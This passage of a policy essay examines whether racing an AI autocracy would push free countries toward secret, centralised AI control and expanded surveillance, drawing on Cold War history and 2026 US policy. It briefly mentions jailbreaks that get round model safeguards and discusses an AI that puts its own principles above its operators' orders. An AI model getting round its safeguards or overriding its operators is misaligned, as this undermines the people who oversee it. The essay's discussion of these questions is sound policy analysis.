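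Allies also helped the United States avoid becoming a garrison state. Supporters of American intervention abroad, as The National Interest recounts, argued that foreign commitments served this purpose, because a country that let a hostile power conquer Europe would have to arm itself permanently at home. By the 1960s West Germany had an army of several hundred thousand, many of them conscripts, on the likely battlefield. The United States could keep its own draft small partly because its allies drafted so many men.

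Nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, whom Friedberg quotes, wrote that they let the United States build the world's most formidable military "even with a weak government". A bomber force needs far fewer people than an army able to fight its way across Europe. This reverses Lasswell's reasoning about bombers, because once weapons became destructive enough, leaders could threaten an enemy without organising the whole population for war.

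Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons left many choices open. Truman proposed universal military training after Hiroshima, and planners used the danger of nuclear attack to argue for moving factories. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons from 1949 and still kept a huge conscript army and a command economy, so the bomb didn't force governments to keep fewer soldiers. But the Soviet Union also had long land borders and an empire to occupy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of anti-statism.

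Britain is a more helpful comparison. After 1945 its government nationalised the coal mines, the railways and for a time the steel industry, so resistance to state power was clearly weaker there than in the United States. Britain also had nuclear weapons, strong allies and the sea as a barrier to invasion. In 1957 it decided to end conscription and rely more on nuclear deterrence, and it called up its last conscripts in 1960, thirteen years before the American draft ended. A democracy evidently did not need anti-statism to give up its mass army. Friedberg's explanation works better for weapons production and economic planning, where Britain and the United States differed most.

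### When rivalry widened freedom

Competition with the Soviet Union also gave Washington a reason to treat some citizens better. The historian and legal scholar Mary Dudziak made this argument about racial segregation in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988). The United States wanted support from newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, where newspapers reported how Americans treated black people. When the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he heard was why America tolerated lynching.

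In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the black families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case about segregated public schools. The department argued that discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly countries doubt American democracy. It quoted a letter from the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown worse over the previous six years and that foreign critics had singled out school segregation. The department also described the embarrassment of segregation in Washington itself, where restaurants turned away dark-skinned foreign officials until learning that the officials were not Americans.

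Dudziak (2004) argues in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that foreign relations were the only reason the department gave for taking part. This is a slight overstatement, because the lawyers also appealed to the government's duty to protect constitutional rights. But foreign relations took up much of their explanation, and the government acted consistently with that concern. When the Court ruled against segregation in May 1954, the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, sent the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

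Dudziak treats foreign policy as one important motive alongside moral conviction and pressure from black Americans, and she doesn't claim that the Cold War determined how the justices voted. Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had been attacking segregation in court since the 1930s. The rivalry probably made the federal government a more willing ally of a movement that already existed.

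Foreign audiences also gave the United States more credit for the appearance of change than for change itself. In 1955 the Supreme Court let school districts desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which allowed long delays. Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 so that nine black students could attend a white high school, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas later adopted rules that let local officials decide which school each child attended, and these kept many schools segregated. When the Court upheld such rules in other southern states, newspapers that had followed Little Rock closely did not report it. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

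The same rivalry harmed many people who wanted reform. Segregationists called civil rights activists communists, and the government punished some who criticised it abroad or linked racism to capitalism and empire. The State Department revoked the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950, and he could not travel freely until 1958. Prosecutors charged the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, then in his eighties, with failing to register as a foreign agent, but a judge threw out the case. Dudziak concludes that the Cold War narrowed what activists could safely say but gave those who stayed within the limits more influence.

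Desegregation also complicates the case for anti-statism, because it shows that a stronger central government can make a country freer. Friedberg acknowledges that many southern politicians who wanted a weak government in Washington were racists. The distrust of central government that helped defeat military training and central planning also protected segregation, and ending segregation took federal courts, troops and eventually laws.

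### A race in social spending

Western governments may also have expanded pensions, health care and unemployment benefits to show workers that capitalism could look after them. Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, tested this with data from 16 Western European countries and five communist ones, including the Soviet Union, from 1961 to 1989. They asked whether social spending in one bloc rose after it had risen in the other. Their model is

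$$\Delta Y = \rho W y + X\beta + \varepsilon$$

ΔY is the yearly change in a country's social spending as a share of its economy, and Wy is the average change in the rival bloc. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly a country followed its rivals. X contains other influences, such as economic growth and the number of elderly people, and β measures their effects. The term ε is the unexplained remainder.

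When the average country in one bloc increased social spending by one extra percentage point, countries in the other bloc increased theirs by about 0.28 points more the following year. The effect was absent in the 1960s, strongest in the 1970s, and not statistically significant in the 1980s.

This is moderate evidence of a race, but weaker evidence for the West alone. The effect of communist spending on Western spending was large in the 1970s but not significant over the whole period. Obinger and Schmitt had expected countries close to the rival bloc to respond more than distant ones, but they didn't, and neither did countries with strong communist parties. If fear of communism was the cause, both factors should probably have mattered. The 1970s were also a decade of oil shocks and slow growth across Europe. Obinger and Schmitt still found an effect after adjusting for the oil crises and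 common trends, but it is hard to rule out every shared cause with only 21 countries.

Social spending can grow without political freedom, and communist governments used benefits to secure loyalty. In the West, though, it did give many people more security and independence. Hogan's finding that military budgets left less money for American housing and education in the early Cold War suggests that the effect of rivalry on social spending varied between countries and decades. Competing with a rival can make a government want to impress its workers while also using up the money it would need to do so.

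### Which explanation fits best?

Distance, allies and nuclear weapons best explain why the United States needed relatively few soldiers. Anti-statism best explains why it used private companies and dropped economic controls so quickly. These security conditions and anti-statism were probably both necessary to defeat universal military training, since Congress could safely refuse it only because the country had other ways to deter an attack. Security conditions made a limited state possible, but Friedberg is right that they did not make it automatic. Americans still had to choose it, and that would have been much harder with a Soviet army on the Canadian border.

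These explanations have different implications for a long rivalry with an AI autocracy. If a cheap deterrent was the main protection, free countries will keep their freedom more easily when a modest effort is enough to make them safe, and distrust of government will help much less when falling slightly behind could mean defeat. If anti-statism was the main protection, much depends on whether the new powers are expensive and visible enough for legislators and voters to refuse them, or can go unnoticed for decades, as the secret files did.

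The benefits of rivalry depended on other countries watching. Washington cared about segregation because countries that had not yet chosen a side could read about it. Competition with an AI autocracy could put similar pressure on free countries if they were seeking allies who valued freedom. The pressure would be weaker if potential allies cared mainly about who had the best AI, and it would not curb abuses that outsiders never saw.

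## Would racing an AI autocracy put AI under secret, central control?

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called the model's *weights*. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and a thief with enough suitable chips can run the copy. Training methods are even harder to guard, because one employee may remember an idea that took a team months to find. Free countries racing an AI autocracy would therefore have good reason to keep the weights and methods secret. They might end up with a *central AI project*, in which the most capable AI comes from one programme that a national government runs or closely directs.

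### From stolen weights to a secret project

Much of the protection against theft is ordinary company security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and recommends keeping fewer copies and giving fewer employees access to them. Stopping the most capable foreign intelligence services would be harder, and companies would probably need their government's help.

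That help would come with conditions. Intelligence agencies share most of what they know about foreign spies only with people who hold security clearances, and applicants must let investigators examine their finances, relatives and foreign contacts. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in other countries, including China, so strict clearance rules would exclude a lot of them. The most sensitive work would move to closed sites with no phones or internet connection. Such sites are expensive, and each one gives spies another place to get in, so a government paying for them would want only a few.

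Outsiders would then struggle to check the work. Members of Congress would learn about it mainly in closed briefings they could not discuss publicly. Courts could rule only if somebody sued, and people rarely sue over a programme they have never heard of. Reporters would need sources willing to risk prison, whereas someone who talks about a private company usually risks a job or a lawsuit. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies urged the Senate to set binding safety standards, citing a summer of AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. If the work had been classified, they might have known very little of this.

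Each of these steps is plausible, but the move from a few projects to one is the least certain. Even under atomic secrecy, the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Both worked for the same government, so their rivalry gave the public little protection. Fear of theft seems more likely to bring AI projects under government direction than to merge them into a single laboratory.

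Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy would work. Spies passed secrets from the wartime atomic project to the Soviet Union despite its security, and spies could bribe, blackmail or persuade AI researchers too. Very strict security would also put off talented people, and gathering the work in one place would make it easier for an enemy to destroy. A rival would keep pace if its spies got in, and might attack before the project succeeded if they didn't.

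The value of secrecy also depends on how far ahead a country is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Stealing a model saves little time if the thief could soon build one as good, so secrecy should be less useful when the lead is small. Officials might still decide that a small lead needs closer guarding, particularly if each generation of AI helps build the next.

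### Would the people who control the AI control the country?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave a country a decisive military advantage, whoever controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage at home, whether that was a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Courts and legislatures could still object, but they could not enforce their decisions. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

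One remedy would be to build an AI system that refuses illegal orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Somebody would have to choose those principles and decide how the system should interpret them, and a secret race would leave little time for public debate about either. They also doubt any safeguard could restrain such a concentrated source of power. If none could, the best remaining hope would be an "enlightened despotism" rather than the free society the race was supposed to defend.

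It is a demanding assumption that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say it would have to bring a very sudden leap in military power and also undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, other countries would see it coming and could sabotage the leader, steal its work or develop similar systems themselves. They think it unlikely that a country could gain a decisive advantage slowly enough for others to predict it.

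In the garrison-state scenario neither side gains that advantage, but much of the argument still holds, because citizens are far easier to overpower than a nuclear-armed state. An AI system that could not find any enemy submarines might still enable the people who control it to arrest an opposition party's leaders and suppress the protests that followed. They could therefore be dangerous at home without being stronger than the foreign rival, as long as their AI was much better than anyone else's in the country.

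The number of AI developers in each country is very important. In a long stalemate, useful methods would probably spread between countries, and they could also spread among companies, universities and state governments within each country, so that no small group had much of an advantage. A central AI project would remove that protection by keeping the best systems in one place, even if the foreign rival's systems were just as good.

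A stalemate also weakens the part of the argument that depends on haste, because legislators would have years to write rules and investigate how officials used the technology. But American intelligence agencies kept illegal programmes going for decades during the Cold War, so more time would not help much if nobody outside could see what officials were doing.

### The calls for a government project in 2024

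In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China. He wanted researchers to have security clearances and work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with data centres cut off from outside networks. He expected the American government to take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with the companies as contractors.

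Aschenbrenner considered the danger of concentrated power, and thought a government with courts, elections and a military chain of command was a safer owner of superintelligence than a start-up with a powerful chief executive. That seems a fair criticism of private control. But the American constitution works partly because no branch of government can overpower the others, and Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could allow one branch to do so.

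In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Congress did not create one. In January 2025 President Donald Trump instead announced Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. That July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories and supercomputers to apply AI to science. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission did not merge the companies' work.

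This resembles the Cold War pattern Friedberg describes, in which the government bought weapons from private firms instead of making them itself. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast could still come true. He was right that the government would become much more involved once models had obvious military uses, but so far it has concentrated on deciding when companies can release their models and who can use them.

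### One Western project or several?

A single project would have some advantages. Foreign spies would have fewer organisations to penetrate, and Western companies would stop racing each other, which might leave more time for safety work. A single project would also put the technology under officials whom voters could remove, at least indirectly.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could give officials so much surveillance and control that the state became despotic, or give companies and other private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them. A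 central AI project would reduce the second danger but increase the first.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging Western AGI projects into one. Merging might reduce racing among Western companies but frighten China into racing harder, and it might leave spies with fewer targets but make the remaining one more valuable. Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power, because a single project would have no domestic competitor, whereas several projects can limit one another and give everyone else a choice of AI systems.

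Forethought's conclusion seems right for a long stalemate. A government could get many of the security benefits by setting strict standards for several companies, but it would struggle to replace the restraint that independent competitors provide. The companies' independence matters as much as their number, so five companies that all need the same official's permission to release a model may restrain each other very little.

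### What has happened in the United States?

Recent American policy is only an early test of these predictions, because China is not yet an entrenched AI autocracy in the argument's sense. China is a one-party state with extensive surveillance, but its government still depends on millions of officials, police officers and soldiers, and nobody has shown that AI makes its overthrow or reform practically impossible. In late 2022 the government abandoned its strict Covid restrictions soon after protests in many cities. The American response to China can therefore show how rivalry first changes a free country, but not how a permanent rival would change it.

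In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The next month the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China. The White House was evidently divided, since it abruptly postponed an executive order on AI in late May and then issued a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

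Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, officials would develop a classified process for testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

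Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company responded by switching the models off for all customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the company would do this and had effectively created a licensing system. Officials seem to have feared that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities.

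OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, calling the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval system.

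The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people at White House briefings, that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log everyone who used them. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk. Companies not invited to the briefings did not know what it contained.

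The United States does not have a central AI project. Private companies still decide what to build, hire their own researchers and compete with each other. But the government has gained considerable influence over their releases through a partly secret process in which the NSA has an important role, and that process could become part of a central project. The government's intervention in June was not a lasting ban, since Anthropic had released a newer Fable model to the public by November.

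### Could the courts and Congress stop it?

The legal basis for this influence looks weak. In June Just Security argued that the president could not create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. The Harvard Law Review questions whether export law fits the June directive. Officials could in principle have put the models on a list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to that list.

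A weak legal basis matters less when companies cooperate. OpenAI accepted the request to limit GPT-5.6, so there was no government order for a court to review. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". A company that needs government contracts and quick approvals has a strong reason to agree, so the government can get much of what a licensing law would give it without having to defend such a law.

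The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this power politically. Under secret rules, he could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. The Center presents these cases as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if one did.

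Distrust of government power has at least produced organised opposition. In September 2026 a coalition that included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative small-government group, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may need to stay secret, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench them. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had raised the same concern. Friedberg's anti-statism seems to persist here, although the White House had not published the framework by mid-October.

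Congress could replace the informal system with a public one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by early December.

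Two of these proposals would increase central control, and the SAFE AI Act would come closest to government direction of AI development. But a regulator with published standards and duties set by Congress is easier to challenge than officials who make private requests. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. Judicial review would only partly reduce this risk. But the government has already acquired a choke point without legislation, and refusing to pass a law would not remove it.

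### Was China the reason?

| Measure | Effect on control or disclosure | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | More government control over who can use advanced chips | Rivalry with China |
| Executive order and review framework, June to August 2026 | Early government access to models under partly secret rules | Fear of AI hacking, with some concern about theft by adversaries |
| Directive against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Models temporarily unavailable to customers | Fear of AI hacking, possibly also the administration's dispute with Anthropic |
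| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary safety controls and outside audits | Safety, and a preference for agreements over regulation |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Public rules and federal power to block models | Safety and public concern |
| State disclosure laws | More information for the public and state officials | Safety |

The causes in this table are judgements, and several overlap. Hacking, for example, is a safety problem when criminals do it and part of the rivalry when China does. The executive order mentions protecting American technology from "theft by adversaries", but most of its provisions are about defending computer systems. The directive against Anthropic is especially hard to interpret, and Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted to prevent harm or to hurt a company they disliked.

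The chip rules are the most clearly connected to China, and even they have not tightened steadily. The United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 a rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The next month, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about.

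These rules mostly restrict foreigners, so they are weak evidence that rivalry is centralising control of AI at home. But to enforce them, the government must learn who buys chips and who rents computing power from data centres, and it could later decide to use the same information to supervise American developers.

Rivalry with China has often created pressure against government control of AI, the opposite of what the garrison-state argument predicts. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. When the government limited model releases a year later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the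 limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument's second premise, that competition rewards surveillance, secrecy and central control. If speed matters most, a government may leave its companies alone. But deregulated companies can also keep dangerous research secret, and a law that stops states from demanding information makes this easier. Rivalry could therefore lead to secretive companies in a free country, and later to a secretive government programme if officials decided the technology was too dangerous to leave in private hands.

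### Audits, state laws and private companies

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President J. D. Vance praised the administration's preference at the signing for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which suggests a concern about AI behaviour more than about China.

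Outside auditors could make AI development less secret, depending on what they examine and who can read the results. The companies' promises to hire them are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. If the auditors reported mainly to company boards and intelligence officials, the public might learn little from them.

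State laws require more than the federal framework does, give outsiders facts that it does not, and let states disagree with Washington. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. But California lets companies remove trade secrets and information that could harm national security from what they publish.

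The states also seem to be winning the argument over whether Congress should override their AI laws. A draft bill in June 2026 would have blocked those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable change. If rivalry were steadily concentrating power in Washington, Congress would probably be moving toward overriding state laws.

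Both protections depend on AI development staying largely private. States can require a company to publish its safety plans, but they generally can't regulate the federal government, and a company working on a classified federal contract could withhold a great deal. Competition between companies would also matter less if the government directed them all. Moving to a central AI project would therefore remove several restraints at once, which is a good reason for Congress to debate it openly before a crisis makes it look urgent.

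## Would AI remove the restraints on surveillance and force at home?

Practical limits have helped protect people from their own security agencies, even when laws and courts failed. Watching everyone was too expensive because people had to do the listening and reading. Soldiers and officials could refuse orders. And a government that needed mass armies and millions of workers had to give those people something in return. AI has already made surveillance much cheaper. It could later let governments use force with very few people, and eventually depend less on their citizens' work.

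### Amodei's four tools

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei lists four tools that could help a government seize or keep power. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies or follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could find pockets of disloyalty before they grew. A personal AI agent could deliver propaganda to someone it has talked to for years, having learned how to change their opinions. A ruler could also ask an AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, how best to use the other three.

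Amodei thinks democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He sees autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice as harder cases, because democracies also need them for defence. His main fear here is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, leaving too few "fingers on the button". He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee autonomous weapons directly.

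The propaganda claim is the most speculative of the four. Amodei points to people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while talking to chatbots, which shows that some people are vulnerable. He goes much further, suggesting that stronger systems could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. That would be harder in a country where people can use competing AI systems and read a hostile press.

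Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company, Anthropic, sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and benefits if governments believe that democracies must arm themselves with AI. His proposal to stop selling advanced chips to China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Anthropic lost military business by insisting on two of the limits he wants on democratic governments. That is a reason to think he means what he says about them, though it doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

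### What it costs to watch everyone

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one person in sixty. The same ratio in the United States today would require more than five million people.

A rough calculation suggests that the United States could afford to have AI read everything Americans say. If each of 340 million Americans speaks 15,000 words a day, and a small AI model can read a million words for 20 cents, reading it all would cost about $1 million a day, or less than $400 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would add to the cost, as would using a better model. But even at fifty times the price, the total would be under $20 billion a year, and the United States already spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence.

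Some of this might be legal. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record all public conversations, such as those on street corners, without violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and combine them to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

He may be too pessimistic about the courts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records, even though anyone on the street could have seen many of those movements. It ruled this way partly because following a person for so long used to be difficult and costly. In 2021 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against a Baltimore police programme that photographed most of the city from planes. The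 Supreme Court has not decided whether this reasoning applies to recorded conversations.

### How far do prediction errors protect people?

Surveillance can be cheap and still inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that errors permanently limit AI repression. A system that scores people for risk flags everyone above some threshold. If the government lowers that threshold to catch more real opponents, it also harasses more harmless people, who may then turn against it.

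The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Let *p* be the share of people who are real threats, *s* the share of those threats that the system flags, and *f* the share of harmless people it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It should find nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat, and the police have to investigate everyone it flags or ignore the system.

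The table adds two variations. In one, the government uses a stricter threshold that finds 60% of the threats but flags only 0.1% of harmless people. In the other, it looks for everyone who opposes it, which is 40% of the population.

| Whom the system looks for, among a million people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real threats, 99% accuracy | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
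| 10 real threats, stricter threshold | 6 | About 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 400,000 opponents of the government, 99% accuracy | 396,000 | 6,000 | 98.5% |

The last row is a serious gap in the argument. Opposing the government is normal in a free country, so the problem of rare events does not apply to a system that sorts people by opinion. Errors protect people much better from a government trying to predict who will plant a bomb than from one making Amodei's list of everyone who disagrees with it. A government also does not need predictions to find opposition politicians and journalists, because it already knows their names. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect.

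They also claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, which seems too strong. An AI system could check each flagged person again using other evidence. If the second check were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. In practice the mistakes would often be related. Someone who uses coded language or leaves a phone at home may evade both checks, and both may flag someone with unusual but innocent habits. Extra checks should still help a good deal, and AI makes them cheap to run.

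Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing about how surveillance fails politically. During a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Abuses like this taught people that the codes were unreliable and added to the anger behind that year's protests. But anger restrains a government only if people can act on it, which is less likely once a regime is entrenched.

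### What happened where governments bought AI surveillance?

The economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors found that fewer people protest once public security agencies add AI software to their cameras, according to Olvera's (2024) *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*. Agencies often exaggerate how powerful their systems are, which may account for part of the effect.

Beraja's data on imports are more relevant to free countries. Mature democracies did not become less democratic after importing surveillance AI, even from China, but weak democracies did, whether they bought it from China or the United States. It is unclear whether the technology caused the decline, because countries are more likely to buy surveillance AI after unrest and after their institutions have begun to erode. Leaders who were already planning to restrict freedom may have bought it to help them do so.

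This is fairly good evidence that surveillance software does not by itself ruin an established democracy, but weaker evidence about a long AI rivalry. The imported systems mostly identified faces and tracked people, and could not interpret everything those people said. A study of imports also reveals little about a country like the United States, which develops its own systems and can keep some of them secret.

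*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including licence plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. The researchers found that many of the same features enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as gaps in regulation and users who ignored the rules on human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly. Six deliberately chosen cases can't show how common the features are. But if similar tools do less damage in mature democracies, the surrounding institutions are probably the reason, rather than the design of the tools.

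They also found that splitting a system among many organisations can make it harder to control, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Having several AI developers may stop any one of them from dominating a country, but having several surveillance operators does not protect privacy in the same way.

### Data that the government can buy

American agencies can obtain much of the data they would need without a warrant, because companies sell it. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing habits, mostly for advertising, and brokers resell them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had paid for. The NSA later confirmed that it bought records of internet connections, some entirely within the United States. Immigration and tax investigators have bought location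 data too.

Civil liberties groups call this the "data broker loophole", and in November 2026 they were still asking Congress to close it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The House passed a bill to do so in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

Purchased data used to be less dangerous than it sounds, because most of it has no names attached and analysts had to spend time working out whose phone was whose. AI could identify millions of people at once and combine their movements with what they read and buy.

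Foreign rivalry explains little of this trade. The data exist because advertisers want them, and many of the government agencies that bought them were investigating immigration or ordinary crime. Rivalry has led to some limits on the trade. In 2024 the United States moved to restrict sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries, though its own agencies could still buy such data.

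### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Congress passed it in 2008 to replace surveillance that President George W. Bush had secretly begun after the September 2001 attacks. A special court created by the Act approves the programme's rules once a year but does not approve individual targets. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

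When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches. The FBI made 119,383 of them in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after Congress wrote stricter approval procedures into law. The 2025 figure was still about a third higher than in 2024, an increase the government described as slight in its report. The number of searches may also become a poor measure of intrusion, since an AI model could summarise thousands of people's messages in response to one request.

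Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the court had approved new rules in March that the agencies can rely on until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics demanded major reforms first.

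The official reasons for keeping the programme all concern foreign danger. Senior officials warned Congress that delay would endanger lives in the United States and among troops abroad. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. If that figure is even roughly right, the foreign intelligence is valuable and the stated reason is probably sincere.

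The same reason does much less to justify searching Americans' messages without a warrant. Defenders say agents sometimes need to search before they have enough evidence for a warrant, for example to find and warn the victims of a foreign hacker. That could justify exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent, but it hardly requires warrantless searches in every case.

Domestic politics shaped the law's fate in 2026 much more than foreign danger did. Democratic support collapsed after Trump put Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, temporarily in charge of the intelligence agencies. Three days after the law expired, *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* (Viviani, 2026) reported that the president would support renewal only if Congress also passed a voting bill. A month later, Congress still seemed in no hurry to renew it, according to Roll Call's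 *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

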